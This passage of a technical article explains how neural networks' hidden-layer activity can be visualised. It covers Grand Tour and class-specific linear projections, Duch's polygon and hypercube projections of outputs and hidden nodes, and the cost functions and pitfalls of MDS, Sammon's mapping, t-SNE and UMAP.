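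The main example is a network trained for 99 epochs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The training loss, a measure of error, went almost flat around epochs 14 and 21 and then dropped again. The network had learned eight of the digits early, but it did not start to recognise the digit 1 until epoch 14, or 7 until epoch 21. A fixed linear projection clearly shows each of these two digits suddenly separating from the rest. In the non-linear maps, nearly all the dots moved at once, so the change was hard to find.

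Li and colleagues acknowledge that a plain line chart of the loss for each digit shows the same two events. The tour is more useful to someone who has no reason to split the loss by digit. But the researchers already knew what to look for when they compared the methods, and they did not test whether other people would notice the events.

The tour also showed overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples better than it learns the task. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, most training images settled into the corner for their class, while test images kept moving back and forth between classes. On MNIST, training and test images behaved alike.

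Comparing layers is harder because the fifth node of one layer has no particular relation to the fifth node of the next. Li and colleagues give an example with two nodes in each layer and weights that reverse the sign of both values. If we keep the same projection and move the dots smoothly from the first layer to the second, they all pass through the origin to the opposite side, although their arrangement has not changed.

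The solution uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix of weights into a rotation, a scaling and another rotation:

$$W=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}.$$

The Grand Tour already rotates the data, so it can absorb both rotations. We can then show the first layer as $V^{\mathsf T}h$ and the next, before its activation function, as $\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}h$, so that each coordinate only grows or shrinks between the two. Li and colleagues used this alignment to trace the separation of shoes from other clothing in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, back to layer 5.

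The justification given for the alignment is that rotations matter much less than scalings and non-linear steps. This is reasonable for visualisation but needs some care with rectified linear nodes. Such a node sets negative totals to zero, so a rotation just before it changes which inputs lose information. Two layers that look the same after alignment may therefore behave differently at the next step.

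A final experiment shows that looking only at the last layer can hide a difference visible in an earlier one. Li and colleagues altered 89 images of the digit 8 until the network classified them as 0 with high confidence. In the softmax layer, which is the last, the altered images moved to the corner for 0. In the layer just before it, they stopped near the boundary between the two classes and formed a plane separate from the genuine zeros.

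### Class-specific projections and planned tours

Most of the views in a random tour are not useful. In a guided tour, the program instead searches for views that score highly on an index, such as how well they separate the classes, and moves smoothly between them. *dtour* (2026), which describes a recent tour program, lists indices based on LDA among the options.

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, took a simpler approach and fixed the route in advance. For each class they computed the first principal component of that class's inputs alone. This gave ten directions for ten classes, and a plot of any two directions shows how the network treats those two classes. LDA tries to make the spread within each class small, whereas these directions follow it. (They need not be at right angles, so a tour has to straighten them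 first.)

One of Hoyt and Owen's networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs. In the plots of cars against trucks, the trucks had positive positions along the car direction at layer 30 and negative ones by layer 46. The layers in between had pushed the two classes apart, which makes sense because the network often confused them. Ordinary PCA was less helpful. Even with only the four vehicle classes in the analysis, images of planes sat almost at the origin of the first two components from layer 30 to layer 42. The activations at layer 30 probably did contain information about planes, in directions that the plot left out, because a simple classifier trained on them was already close to the final accuracy over all ten classes. A user who saw only the plot could easily have concluded that the network had not yet recognised planes.

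The class-specific directions also revealed groups within a class. In a second network, trained on Fashion-MNIST, the positions of the bags along the bag direction formed two peaks by layer 27. One peak contained purses with handles that stood well above the bag, and the other contained clutches and satchels. The peaks had nearly merged by the final layers, where the network only had to classify both groups as bags. Sandals also split, into flat and high-heeled ones, although a t-SNE map had not shown two clear groups of sandals. Trousers did not split, which is some evidence that the method doesn't find two groups in every class.

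Hoyt and Owen compared their planned tours with random ones through the space spanned by the same ten directions. The random tours showed that each class formed a comet-like streak pointing away from a common centre, but revealed little about how the streaks lay relative to one another. The planned tours showed which pairs of streaks were at right angles and where the trucks curved towards the cars. Hoyt and Owen were judging routes they had designed themselves, but their conclusion makes sense because every stop on a planned tour has two axes with known meanings.

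### Many views and one memory

More views help only if people can combine them. Ten nodes give 45 plots of one node against another, which fit on a screen, but a layer of 1,000 nodes gives 499,500. A tour needs less space because it shows one frame at a time, but the viewer has to remember where each group was several seconds earlier.

A tour also takes longer to show anything useful as the number of dimensions grows. On average, a random two-dimensional projection keeps $2/n$ of the squared distance between two inputs' activations, where $n$ is the number of nodes. That is 20% for ten nodes and 0.2% for 1,000. A pattern along a single direction will rarely stand out from the variation in all the others.

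The usual solution is to reduce the data with PCA first, as *Casting Multiple Shadows* does, and then tour the remaining components. This brings back the problem with variance, because PCA can drop a low-variance component that matters. The first three components of the counting network's activity hold 91% of the variance, but the fourth mattered most for the network's answer. A tour of only the first three would never reach a view in which a straight line separates the odd inputs from the even ones, while a tour of all four eventually would.

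There is some evidence that people can find hidden structure in data by rotating a view of it. In a user study reported in *The Subspace Voyager* (2016), participants looked for a stick-shaped structure in a cloud of points. Nobody found it in a grid of static plots, each showing two variables. When the same people could rotate the view with a trackball, all of them found it, in 48 seconds on average. However, the stick was visible only at an angle that the static plots could not show. The participants also controlled the rotation, so the study provides little evidence about how much people remember from an animation that runs by itself. Li and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on whether animations or rows of small static pictures work better in general.

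Users who control the tour have less to remember, because they can stop, go back and look again. But *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours* (2022) points out that nobody can steer through all possible projections by hand. *dtour* therefore combines an overview with guided, manual and random tours in one program, and can display a million points. When a view looks interesting, the user can save its weights and apply them to inputs that were not used in the search. If a gap between two classes disappears with the new inputs, it was probably due to chance in the old ones.

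## What does a projection onto the corners of a polygon or hypercube show?

Each output node of a classifier stands for one class, so the directions in its output layer have a known meaning, whereas PCA has to find its directions in the activations. In 2003, Duch used this to draw a network's outputs on a polygon with one corner for each class. An input that the network confidently assigns to a class lands at that class's corner, and doubtful inputs land elsewhere. The method uses only the outputs, so it works for any classifier that gives a continuous score for each class.

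### From outputs to corners

Two classes need no projection, because we can plot the first output horizontally and the second vertically. Confident answers then lie near (1,0) and (0,1), inputs that the network does not recognise lie near (0,0), and inputs for which both outputs are high lie near (1,1).

For $K$ classes, numbered from 0, Duch puts the corner for class $j$ at

$$x_j=\tfrac12+r\cos\Big(\varphi+\frac{2\pi j}{K}\Big),\qquad y_j=\tfrac12\tan\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}-\frac{\pi}{K}\Big)+r\sin\Big(\varphi+\frac{2\pi j}{K}\Big),$$

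with $\varphi=-\frac{\pi}{2}-\frac{\pi}{K}$ and $r=1\big/\,2\cos\big(\frac{\pi}{2}-\frac{\pi}{K}\big)$. This gives a regular polygon with sides of length 1. The triangle for three classes has its corners at (0,0), (1,0) and (0.5, 0.87).

Two conditions then fix the position of every other input. If one output is 1 and the rest are 0, the dot must land on the corner for that class. If all the outputs are 1, it must land on the centre. Duch writes these conditions as $2K+2$ linear equations. Their solution is simple. If $c$ is the centre, $p_j$ the corner for class $j$ and $o_j$ the output for that class, the dot lands at

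$$c+\sum_j o_j\,(p_j-c).$$

Each output moves the dot from the centre towards its own corner, by a distance proportional to its value. In the triangle, this gives the following positions:

| Outputs | Position of the dot |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Corner for the first class |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | Halfway between the centre and that corner |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Midpoint of the edge between the first two classes |
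| (1, 1, 0) | Outside the triangle, beyond that midpoint |
| (0, 0, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) or (1, 1, 1) | Centre |

Dots can fall outside the triangle because logistic output nodes work independently and their values don't have to add up to 1. Each value is between 0 and 1, so the dots can fall anywhere in a hexagon.

A dot at the centre of the triangle may represent an input that the network assigns to none of the three classes or to all of them. A softmax layer removes this ambiguity because its outputs always add up to 1, and with three classes the triangle then loses no information. For logistic outputs, we could colour each dot by the sum of its outputs to restore the missing value.

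### Four or more classes

With four classes, different outputs can be plotted at the same point even after a softmax. The outputs (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) all fall at the centre of the square. The first splits the probability equally between two classes, the second between the other two, and the third among all four.

Changing the order of the corners helps separate these outputs. If the second and third classes swap places, the first two outputs move to the midpoints of opposite edges, while the third stays at the centre. The two squares together determine all four softmax probabilities. Four classes have only three different orders around a square, but ten classes have 181,440 orders around a decagon, so a user cannot look at them all.

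With five classes, two inputs can even share a dot when the network assigns them to different classes. The outputs (0.38, 0, 0.62, 0, 0) and (0, 0.62, 0, 0.38, 0) land on the same point of the pentagon, where two of its diagonals cross. The network would assign the first input to the third class and the second input to the second class.

The pentagon also makes equally distinct classes look unequal, since adjacent corners are 1 apart and the others 1.62.

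A regular polygon isn't always the layout with the least stress. Duch's *Visualization of hypercubes and simplexes in high dimensions* shows flat drawings of equally distant points, found by an optimisation program. For eight to ten points, the best drawing had one point in the middle of a ring. A class placed there would be hard to tell apart from undecided inputs, which also land in the middle. The polygon distorts distances more, but it keeps every class out of the centre.

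A related method, RadViz, divides the weighted sum of its corner positions by the sum of the values. An input with outputs (0.2, 0, 0) therefore lands exactly on the first corner, as if the network were certain, whereas Duch's formula leaves it near the centre. RadViz can also put different inputs on the same spot. As a remedy, *visualization of multivariate data* suggests letting users move the corners and watch how the dots respond.

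### Training on the Wine data

Duch's main example is the Wine dataset, which describes 178 wines by thirteen measurements, such as alcohol content and colour intensity. The wines come from three grape varieties, which form classes of 59, 71 and 48 wines. Two hidden nodes are enough to separate the classes perfectly.

Duch trained a network with three hidden nodes 20 times, each time from different random weights. The initial weights were small, so all the outputs began near 0.5 and the dots near the centre. After five iterations, the best network made 27 errors and the worst made 107, as many as a network that assigned every wine to the largest class would make.

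After ten iterations, the best network made 5 errors and the worst made 71. In the best network, four wines of the first class were still near the corner for the second, so the boundary around the second class was too close to the first. In the worst network, the third class was well separated, but the dots for the other two classes lay near the centre and extended beyond the edge between their corners. Many of these wines had high outputs for both classes.

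The error count of 71 alone would not have shown this. Duch attributes the problem to saturated logistic nodes, whose values were so close to 1 that small weight changes had almost no effect, so training would correct it only slowly. Duch suggests restarting, shrinking the weights or adding random numbers to them. Another suggestion is to train only on the wines whose outputs are closer to 0.5, where weight changes have more effect.

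Two of the networks made no errors on the training wines after 30 iterations, and nearly all of their dots were at the corners. In one of them, however, the dots for a few wines from the first two classes were apart from the rest. This network did significantly worse on new wines, misclassifying several that resembled the isolated ones. The isolated dots were a reason to distrust the network before the test, but only testing it on new wines could confirm that they mattered.

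Networks with too few hidden nodes produced a different pattern. Duch trained two networks with one hidden node each, and they made 6 and 59 errors. In both, one class reached its corner while the other two stayed in the middle of the triangle. More training would not help, because each output node receives only one number from the hidden layer. As that number grows, the node's output can only rise or only fall. If one class lies between the other two on this scale, no output can be high for that class alone.

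At the other extreme, Duch trained a network with 30 hidden nodes on two-thirds of the wines, then plotted all the wines. The network made no errors on the training wines, but several of the others landed near the centre because the network's outputs for them were all low. This sign of overfitting was visible only because the plot included wines that the network had not seen in training.

### Adding noise

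A plot of the available wines does not show how the network would treat slightly different ones, so Duch added small random numbers to the wines' measurements and plotted the network's outputs for these altered copies. A user could count how many copies change class without a plot, but the polygon also shows which classes they move towards and how confident the network is about them.

In the network with 30 hidden nodes, random changes with a standard deviation of only 0.02 produced lines of dots between the corners and the centre. Along such a line, the output for one class falls and no other output rises. So in some regions close to ordinary wines, the network did not assign the input to any class.

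Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, reduced this problem. Duch's version adds a penalty for large weights, with strength $\alpha$, to the training error. Large weights make a logistic node behave almost like a step function. For an input 0.1 beyond the node's boundary, a weight of 5 gives an output of 0.62, while a weight of 50 gives a far more confident 0.99 with the boundary in the same place.

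With three hidden nodes and 5% noise, the results were:

| $\alpha$ | Dots for the original wines | Dots for the noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collapsed onto the three corners | Some on the lines from the corners to the centre |
| 0.05 | Still very close to the corners | None left at the centre |
| 1 and 5 | More spread out, with similar wines from different classes closer together | Almost all near the correct corners, even at 5 |

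Duch treats very tight clusters as a sign of overconfidence, and the noisy copies support this. The network without regularisation had the tightest clusters, so a user who saw only the original wines would probably prefer it. The largest value of $\alpha$ is not the best either, because a very strong penalty makes the network misclassify some of the original wines.

Two networks each made one error on the training wines, but with 2% noise, one was more likely to confuse the second and third classes, and the other the first and second. If one of these mistakes is more serious, that is a reason to prefer the network less likely to make it, even though both have the same accuracy.

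Duch also tried a radial-basis-function (RBF) network, whose hidden nodes each respond most strongly to inputs near a chosen point. With six hidden nodes, it made one error. Its dots were more spread out than those of the ordinary network, but noise moved them less. At 15% noise, an ordinary network with six hidden nodes and light regularisation made fewer errors, but it placed many copies near the wrong corners, meaning it misclassified them with high confidence.

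The Satimage data, from the Landsat satellite, were a harder test. Each input has 36 values, for a square of nine pixels in four spectral bands, and Duch used 3,397 inputs from five soil classes. A network with 30 hidden nodes separated most of them, and most of its errors were between the third and fourth classes. Duch then made 100 noisy copies of one input from each class. The copies from three of the classes all stayed in the right cluster. Many copies from the other two moved to the centre or towards a wrong corner, and some landed in the middle of a wrong cluster.

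These copies show that the network had sharp boundaries close to real inputs, but five starting points out of 3,397 are too few to show how common such boundaries are. A dot at the centre of the pentagon can mean that the input produced no strong output, as Duch reads it, or that several strong outputs balanced each other, so a user should check the output values.

Random noise changes each measurement independently, whereas the measurements of real wines may rise and fall together. Some of the noisy copies may therefore describe wines that could not exist, and a network's mistakes on those copies matter less.

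### Hidden nodes on a hypercube

The polygon can show that two classes overlap in the outputs, but not whether the hidden layer had already merged them. In 2004, Duch introduced a projection of the hidden nodes' activity onto a lattice of hypercube corners. If the values of $n$ nodes all lie between 0 and 1, the activation vectors lie in an $n$-dimensional cube, whose $2^n$ corners are the combinations in which every node is either fully on or fully off.

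One simple way to arrange the corners for four nodes on a lattice is to plot $h_1+2h_2$ horizontally and $h_3+2h_4$ vertically, which gives each of the sixteen corners its own place on a four-by-four grid. The five activation vectors of the four-bit counting network land at (0,0), (1,0), (3,0), (3,1) and (3,3). The vector 0010, which the earlier zigzag projection placed on top of 1000, has its own position at (0,1), so a user could see the fault that produced it.

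This works only when the nodes are almost fully on or off. If $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0.5, the horizontal position is 2, the same as when $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1. The distances are also uneven, since switching on $h_2$ moves a dot twice as far as switching on $h_1$. The number of corners doubles with every node, so a layer of 20 nodes has more than a million. Rectified linear nodes have no upper limit, so their activations are not confined to a unit cube.

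### Parity with radial-basis nodes

Duch demonstrated the pictures of hidden space on parity problems, using RBF networks. A Gaussian node in such a network has the value

$$h=e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the input to the node's centre and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the response falls off. Parity is hard for nodes of this kind because they respond similarly to neighbouring inputs, which here have opposite answers. Grochowski and Duch (2009) report that a support vector machine with Gaussian functions, a classifier that normally keeps only the training examples it needs for its boundary, has to keep all of them.

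A small example shows what the hidden space can look like. Suppose we give a network two Gaussian nodes, one centred on the input with all bits 0 and the other on the input with all bits 1. If $m$ of the $n$ bits are 1, the squared distances to the two centres are $m$ and $n-m$. Multiplying the two node values gives $e^{-n/2\sigma^2}$, which is the same for every input, so all the dots lie on one hyperbola. For four bits and $\sigma^2=2$, they land here:

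| Inputs that are 1 | Position $(h_1,h_2)$ | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.37) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.78, 0.47) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.61) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.47, 0.78) | 1 |
| 4 | (0.37, 1) | 0 |

The groups are clearly separate, but their classes alternate along the curve. A straight line can cross this curve at most twice. Two crossings are enough for XOR, which has three groups, but four-bit parity needs four crossings. The output node therefore can't separate the classes, even though the hidden layer has sorted the inputs by their number of 1s.

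*Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (Duch, 2018) describes a network with the same problem. It had two Gaussian nodes and was trained on a version of XOR with noisy inputs. Training placed one node in a corner cluster and the other near the centre of the square. The inputs formed three clean clusters in hidden space, and assigning each new input to the class of its nearest neighbour there gave 100% accuracy. The network's linear output was only 50% accurate, no better than guessing. A user who saw the hidden space would know to change the output layer and keep the hidden one. In the stuck XOR network of Rumelhart and colleagues, the hidden layer had merged inputs with different answers, so a new output layer would not have helped.

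Duch's solution is to allow several clusters per class. He calls a dataset $k$-separable if its points, projected onto some line, fall into $k$ separate intervals that each contain only one class. A simple rule can then assign a class to each interval. Parity on $n$ bits is $(n+1)$-separable, because the sum of the bits gives an input's position along the diagonal of the hypercube and takes $n+1$ values. Fewer than 3% of the 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four bits need only two intervals, so the counting network's several clusters per class are normal for logical problems.

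Gaussian nodes also limit where dots can appear at all. Depending on the network's parameters, inputs can reach only some parts of the hypercube, which Duch calls admissible spaces. For two Gaussian nodes of equal width, we can work out the main limit. If their centres are a distance $D$ apart, an input's distances to the two centres must add up to at least $D$. It cannot be very close to both, so the two values can never both exceed

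$$e^{-D^2/8\sigma^2}.$$

In the four-bit example, this limit is 0.78. The area above and to the right of (0.78, 0.78) would stay empty for any input, even one with values between 0 and 1. The counting network likewise leaves eleven of its sixteen corners empty. An empty area in a picture of hidden activity may therefore come from the design of the nodes rather than from the data.

The type of node also determines where unusual inputs appear. An input far from every Gaussian centre gives values near 0 for all the nodes, so its dot lands near the origin. Logistic nodes usually give values close to 0 or 1 for a very distant input, so its dot lands near a corner of the hypercube. A wine unlike any in the training set could then land among ordinary wines and appear to belong clearly to their class.

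## How do non-linear maps such as t-SNE place the points?

A linear projection computes each dot's position directly from the input's activation vector, whereas most non-linear maps find the positions by repeated adjustment. A program puts a dot on the plane for every input, measures how badly the picture matches the hidden space, and moves the dots a little at a time until the match stops improving. The measure of mismatch is called a cost function, and it largely determines what the finished map can show. Metric multidimensional scaling, Sammon's mapping, t-SNE and UMAP use different cost functions, so a picture that is nearly perfect under one can be poor under another.

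### Metric multidimensional scaling

Metric multidimensional scaling (MDS) tries to preserve every distance. If $\delta_{ij}$ is the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ in hidden space and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between their dots, it minimises the stress

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(\delta_{ij}-d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}\delta_{ij}^2}},$$

which is 0 if every distance is right. Other versions scale the sum differently. Cantareira and colleagues, for example, divide every hidden distance by the largest one and then average the squared errors.

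We can picture every pair of dots as joined by a spring whose resting length is their distance in hidden space. The spring pushes the dots apart if they are too close and pulls them together if they are too far apart. The program moves each dot a small step in the direction of the total force on it, and repeats this until the forces balance.

The squared error depends only on how many units a distance is off, so being off by half a unit adds the same squared error whether two inputs are 1 apart or 100 apart, although it is a much larger fraction of the shorter distance. MDS is therefore better at showing the overall arrangement of the data than which inputs are nearest neighbours. If the stress is low, the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them are roughly in proportion, and an input far from all the others lands outside the main cloud. The horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning,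 because rotating or flipping the map doesn't change any distances.

Stress is sensitive to the error in the PCA plot of the four-bit counting network, where 0000 and 1000 were 0.28 apart instead of 1, as were 1111 and 1110. The plot's stress is 0.19, and 84% of the squared error comes from the 8 pairs of inputs, out of 120, at these positions. If we count each of the five activation vectors once, PCA puts 0000 and 1000 0.71 apart, and the layout with the least stress puts them about 0.85 apart.

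### Sammon's mapping

Sammon's mapping (1969) gives short distances more weight by dividing each squared error by the original distance:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i<j}\delta_{ij}}\sum_{i<j}\frac{(\delta_{ij}-d_{ij})^2}{\delta_{ij}}.$$

An error of half a unit now counts a hundred times as much between inputs 1 apart as between inputs 100 apart. The map can be read like an MDS map, except that its short distances are somewhat more reliable and its long ones less so.

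van der Maaten and Hinton object that the formula goes too far for inputs that are extremely close together. Suppose two inputs are 0.01 apart and the map puts them 0.11 apart. That error costs a hundred times as much as drawing a distance of 1 as 1.1, although a user would call both pairs of inputs close neighbours. Identical inputs make the formula divide by zero, so for the counting network we would have to merge the sixteen inputs into five points first.

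In a comparison on 6,000 MNIST digits, Sammon's mapping produced a ball in which only the digits 0, 1 and 7 were somewhat separate from the rest. It did better on 400 photographs of 40 people's faces, placing many pictures of the same person fairly close together, but no person's pictures formed a clearly separate group. Both maps used pixel values, so they show how the method behaves but not what a trained network's hidden activity would look like.

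### t-SNE

The full name of t-SNE is t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding. It replaces distances with probabilities of being neighbours. For each input $i$, it centres a Gaussian curve on the activation vector $h_i$ and computes

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

This is the probability of picking $j$ as a neighbour of $i$ when nearer inputs are more likely to be picked. Each input has its own width $\sigma_i$. The user sets a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each input should have, and the program searches for the widths that produce it. If an input's probability were split equally among 30 others, its perplexity would be exactly 30.

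With a perplexity of 3 on the counting network's five activation vectors, t-SNE assigns 56% of the probability for 0000 to 1000, 26% to 1100, 12% to 1110 and 6% to 1111. The vector 1100 is in the middle of the path and has two neighbours at distance 1, so t-SNE uses a narrower Gaussian to reach the same perplexity. It assigns 43% of the probability for 1100 to each of these neighbours and 7% to each end of the path.

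The next step is to combine the two directions into one number for each pair,

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. An isolated input still has a total of at least $1/2n$ with the others, so its dot always has some influence on the cost. In the plane, the corresponding number is

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+d_{ij}^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+d_{kl}^2)^{-1}}.$$

The numerator comes from a Student t-distribution, which has a much heavier tail than a Gaussian. The older method, SNE, uses a Gaussian in the plane, $e^{-d^2}$, which falls to one half at a distance of 0.83 and to one hundredth at 2.1. The t-SNE numerator falls to one half at 1 and to one hundredth only at 9.9. Close neighbours can therefore stay close while moderately distant inputs move much further out, which relieves the crowding problem.

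Finally, the program moves the dots to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

$$\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

Two dots attract each other if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, and repel each other if it is smaller. In van der Maaten and Hinton's experiments, the dots started at random positions very close together and moved for 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps, the program multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4. This early exaggeration pulls the dots for similar inputs into tight clumps that can still move past one another.

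The divergence increases much more when the map separates neighbours than when it places distant points close together. A pair with a large $p_{ij}$ and a small $q_{ij}$ adds a large term to the sum. A pair with a small $p_{ij}$ and a large $q_{ij}$ adds almost nothing directly, but it leaves less probability for the other pairs because the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1.

### Three judgements of one picture

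The PCA plot of the counting network shows how much the cost functions differ. The table treats the plot as a candidate map for each method, with each activation vector counted once for t-SNE:

| Pair | Distance in hidden space | Distance in the PCA plot | Squared error | Sammon's error | Target $p_{ij}$ | $q_{ij}$ in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 and 1000 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.098 | 0.095 |
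| 1000 and 1100 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| 0000 and 1111 | 2 | 1.70 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.026 |

The closeness of 0000 and 1000 is by far the worst error in the table for MDS and Sammon's mapping, but almost exactly right for t-SNE. The largest mismatch for t-SNE is between 1000 and 1100. PCA had drawn the distance between these two almost perfectly, but t-SNE would pull them closer together.

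A straight row of dots in counting order, with outer steps of length 1 and inner steps of 1.14, suits t-SNE far better. Every $q_{ij}$ in this row is within 0.007 of its target. The row corrects the distortion in PCA's map, because 0000 is now about as far from 1000 as 1000 is from 1100. But like any map that straightens the path, it puts the two ends too far apart, so a user could read the order of the five groups from it but not how different the first and last are.

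### Clusters and single dots in a t-SNE map

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Distill, 2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson tested t-SNE on artificial data with a known shape. One dataset had two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, but both looked about the same size in the t-SNE maps. To match the chosen perplexity, t-SNE gives inputs in a sparse cluster wide Gaussians and inputs in a dense cluster narrow ones, which evens out the cluster sizes. The size of a cluster on the map therefore does not show how varied its activation vectors are.

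The gaps between clusters are only slightly more informative. Another test used three clusters of 50 points, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the map showed this difference well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. When each cluster had 200 points, none of the perplexities tested showed the difference well.

In a t-SNE map of digit images, a dot in the middle of the sevens probably does belong with the sevens, but most of the dots right beside it are not the inputs most similar to it. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 digits using a variant of t-SNE that also drew on 54,000 digits not shown. Predicting each digit's class from its nearest dot gave an error of 5.13%, slightly better than the 5.75% from using the nearest neighbour among the original pixel values. But Böhm, Berens and Kobak found that a default t-SNE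 map of all 70,000 digits kept only 34% of each digit's 15 nearest neighbours.

The same comparison paper includes an example using photographs of 20 objects, each rotated through 72 angles. On the t-SNE map, the photographs of many objects formed closed loops, which is the correct shape. If an object looked similar from the front and the back, its loop was pinched so that the two views were close together. The photographs of four toy cars formed four parallel strips, aligned by viewing angle, because different cars looked similar from the same side. These shapes are informative, even though distances between separate objects on such a map may not be.

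### UMAP

Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) comes from McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, who derive it from topology. In practice, it builds a network of links between neighbouring inputs and then draws that network. For each input $i$, the program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours (15 by default) and gives the link to neighbour $j$ the weight

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\delta_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

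where $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. It chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. If the link has weight $u$ from one end and $u'$ from the other, the combined weight is $v_{ij}=u+u'-uu'$.

In the plane, each pair has a similarity $w_{ij}$ that is close to 1 for nearby dots and falls towards 0 with distance. The program then tries to minimise the cross-entropy. Without the parts that moving the dots cannot change, it is

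$$\sum_{i,j}\left[v_{ij}\log\frac{1}{w_{ij}}+(1-v_{ij})\log\frac{1}{1-w_{ij}}\right].$$

The first term is large when strongly linked inputs are far apart on the map, and the second is large when unlinked inputs are close together. In theory, UMAP therefore penalises false neighbours as well as missing ones.

For the counting network, all four steps along the path have weight 1. In the PCA plot, 0000 and 1000 are too close, while 1000 and 1100 are almost the right distance apart, so the first term is smaller for 0000 and 1000. Like t-SNE, UMAP would pull 1000 and 1100 together.

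Because UMAP subtracts $\rho_i$, it can draw an input that is unlike anything else in the dataset right next to ordinary ones. Suppose $k$ is 3. An input whose nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3 has links with weights 1, 0.41 and 0.17, and so does an input whose nearest neighbours are at distances 101, 102 and 103. t-SNE has a similar weakness, since it gives an isolated input a very wide Gaussian. Neither map reliably shows whether an input is unusual, so it is better to check the input's distances in hidden space.

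Cluster sizes in UMAP are unreliable for the same reason. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes a version called DensMAP that is designed to preserve density as well.

### Attraction and repulsion

Computing the repulsion between all pairs of dots would be slow, so each time UMAP's layout step pulls two linked dots together, it pushes one of them away from only a few randomly chosen dots (five by default). Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, showed that this shortcut has a large effect on the map. They wrote a version that includes all of the repulsion and ran it on the 70,000 MNIST digits. To get a map resembling ordinary UMAP, they had to reduce the repulsion to about one ten-thousandth of the formula's value. At full strength, the repulsion dominated and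 the map was much worse.

UMAP's compact, well-separated clusters therefore come largely from the sampling shortcut rather than its topological theory. The second term of the cross-entropy, which penalises false neighbours, is far weaker in practice than UMAP's formula suggests. The effective repulsion is also inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so the balance between attraction and repulsion differs between maps of 10,000 and 70,000 inputs, even with the same settings. *Manifold learning* (2023), a review, still describes the theory of UMAP as very limited.

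Böhm and colleagues then multiplied the attraction in t-SNE by a constant factor throughout the run and not just at the start. This produced a whole range of maps of the same digits:

| Attraction factor | Appearance of the map | Share of 15 nearest neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard t-SNE) | Ten separate digits with little space between them | 34% |
| 4 (similar to UMAP) | Smaller clusters with wide gaps, in which 4, 7 and 9 form one group and 3, 5 and 8 another | 12% |
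| 30 (similar to ForceAtlas2, a program for drawing networks) | All the clusters connected | 6% |

The maps show the same data, so the wide gaps in the second map do not mean that the classes are further apart in the data. The map with the most convincing clusters also keeps far fewer of the nearest neighbours than standard t-SNE.

Stronger attraction can still be the better choice. In an artificial dataset of 20 clusters arranged in a row in 50 dimensions, standard t-SNE showed the clusters but lost their order. With a factor of 30, the map showed the row, but the individual clusters almost disappeared. For hidden activity, standard t-SNE is therefore better suited to studying small groups of inputs, and stronger attraction to studying gradual changes, such as those along a path from one class to another. No single map shows both well, so it makes sense to draw at least two.

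### Perplexity and the number of neighbours

van der Maaten and Hinton describe the results as fairly robust to the choice of perplexity, with typical values between 5 and 50. Distill's examples suggest more caution. In 500 points drawn at random from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions, a perplexity of 2 produced what looked like distinct clusters, while at 30 the dots were spread evenly. In a different test, a very tight group of 75 points lay inside a much wider group of 75 in 50 dimensions. At a perplexity of 30 the map showed one group surrounding the other, though it greatly exaggerated the size of the tight group. At 50 the outer group became a thin ring, which a user could easily mistake for a closed loop in the data.

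Perplexity also limits how small a group the map can separate. If a network handles eight inputs unusually and the perplexity is 30, t-SNE counts many ordinary inputs as neighbours of each of the eight. The forces may then pull the eight dots into a larger cluster. A user looking for rare failures should try lower values too, but those values also produce clusters from noise.

The number of neighbours in UMAP involves the same compromise. McInnes and colleagues demonstrate it with random points that fill a cube evenly, each coloured by its position. The points have no clusters, but a map made with few neighbours still appears to have structure. Using more neighbours averages over the noise but loses fine detail. UMAP's other main setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly the dots can pack together. McInnes and colleagues call it essentially aesthetic, so a map with loose clusters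 and one with tight clusters may show the same links.

*Manifold learning* calls choosing the number of neighbours for t-SNE an unsolved problem. The best number depends on the size of the groups, which the user is often trying to find out.

### Starting positions and random seeds

The functions that t-SNE and UMAP minimise have many local minima, which are layouts that no small movement of the points can improve. The starting positions influence which minimum the program stops in. Two runs with different random seeds can give different maps, because the seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, including any random starting positions.

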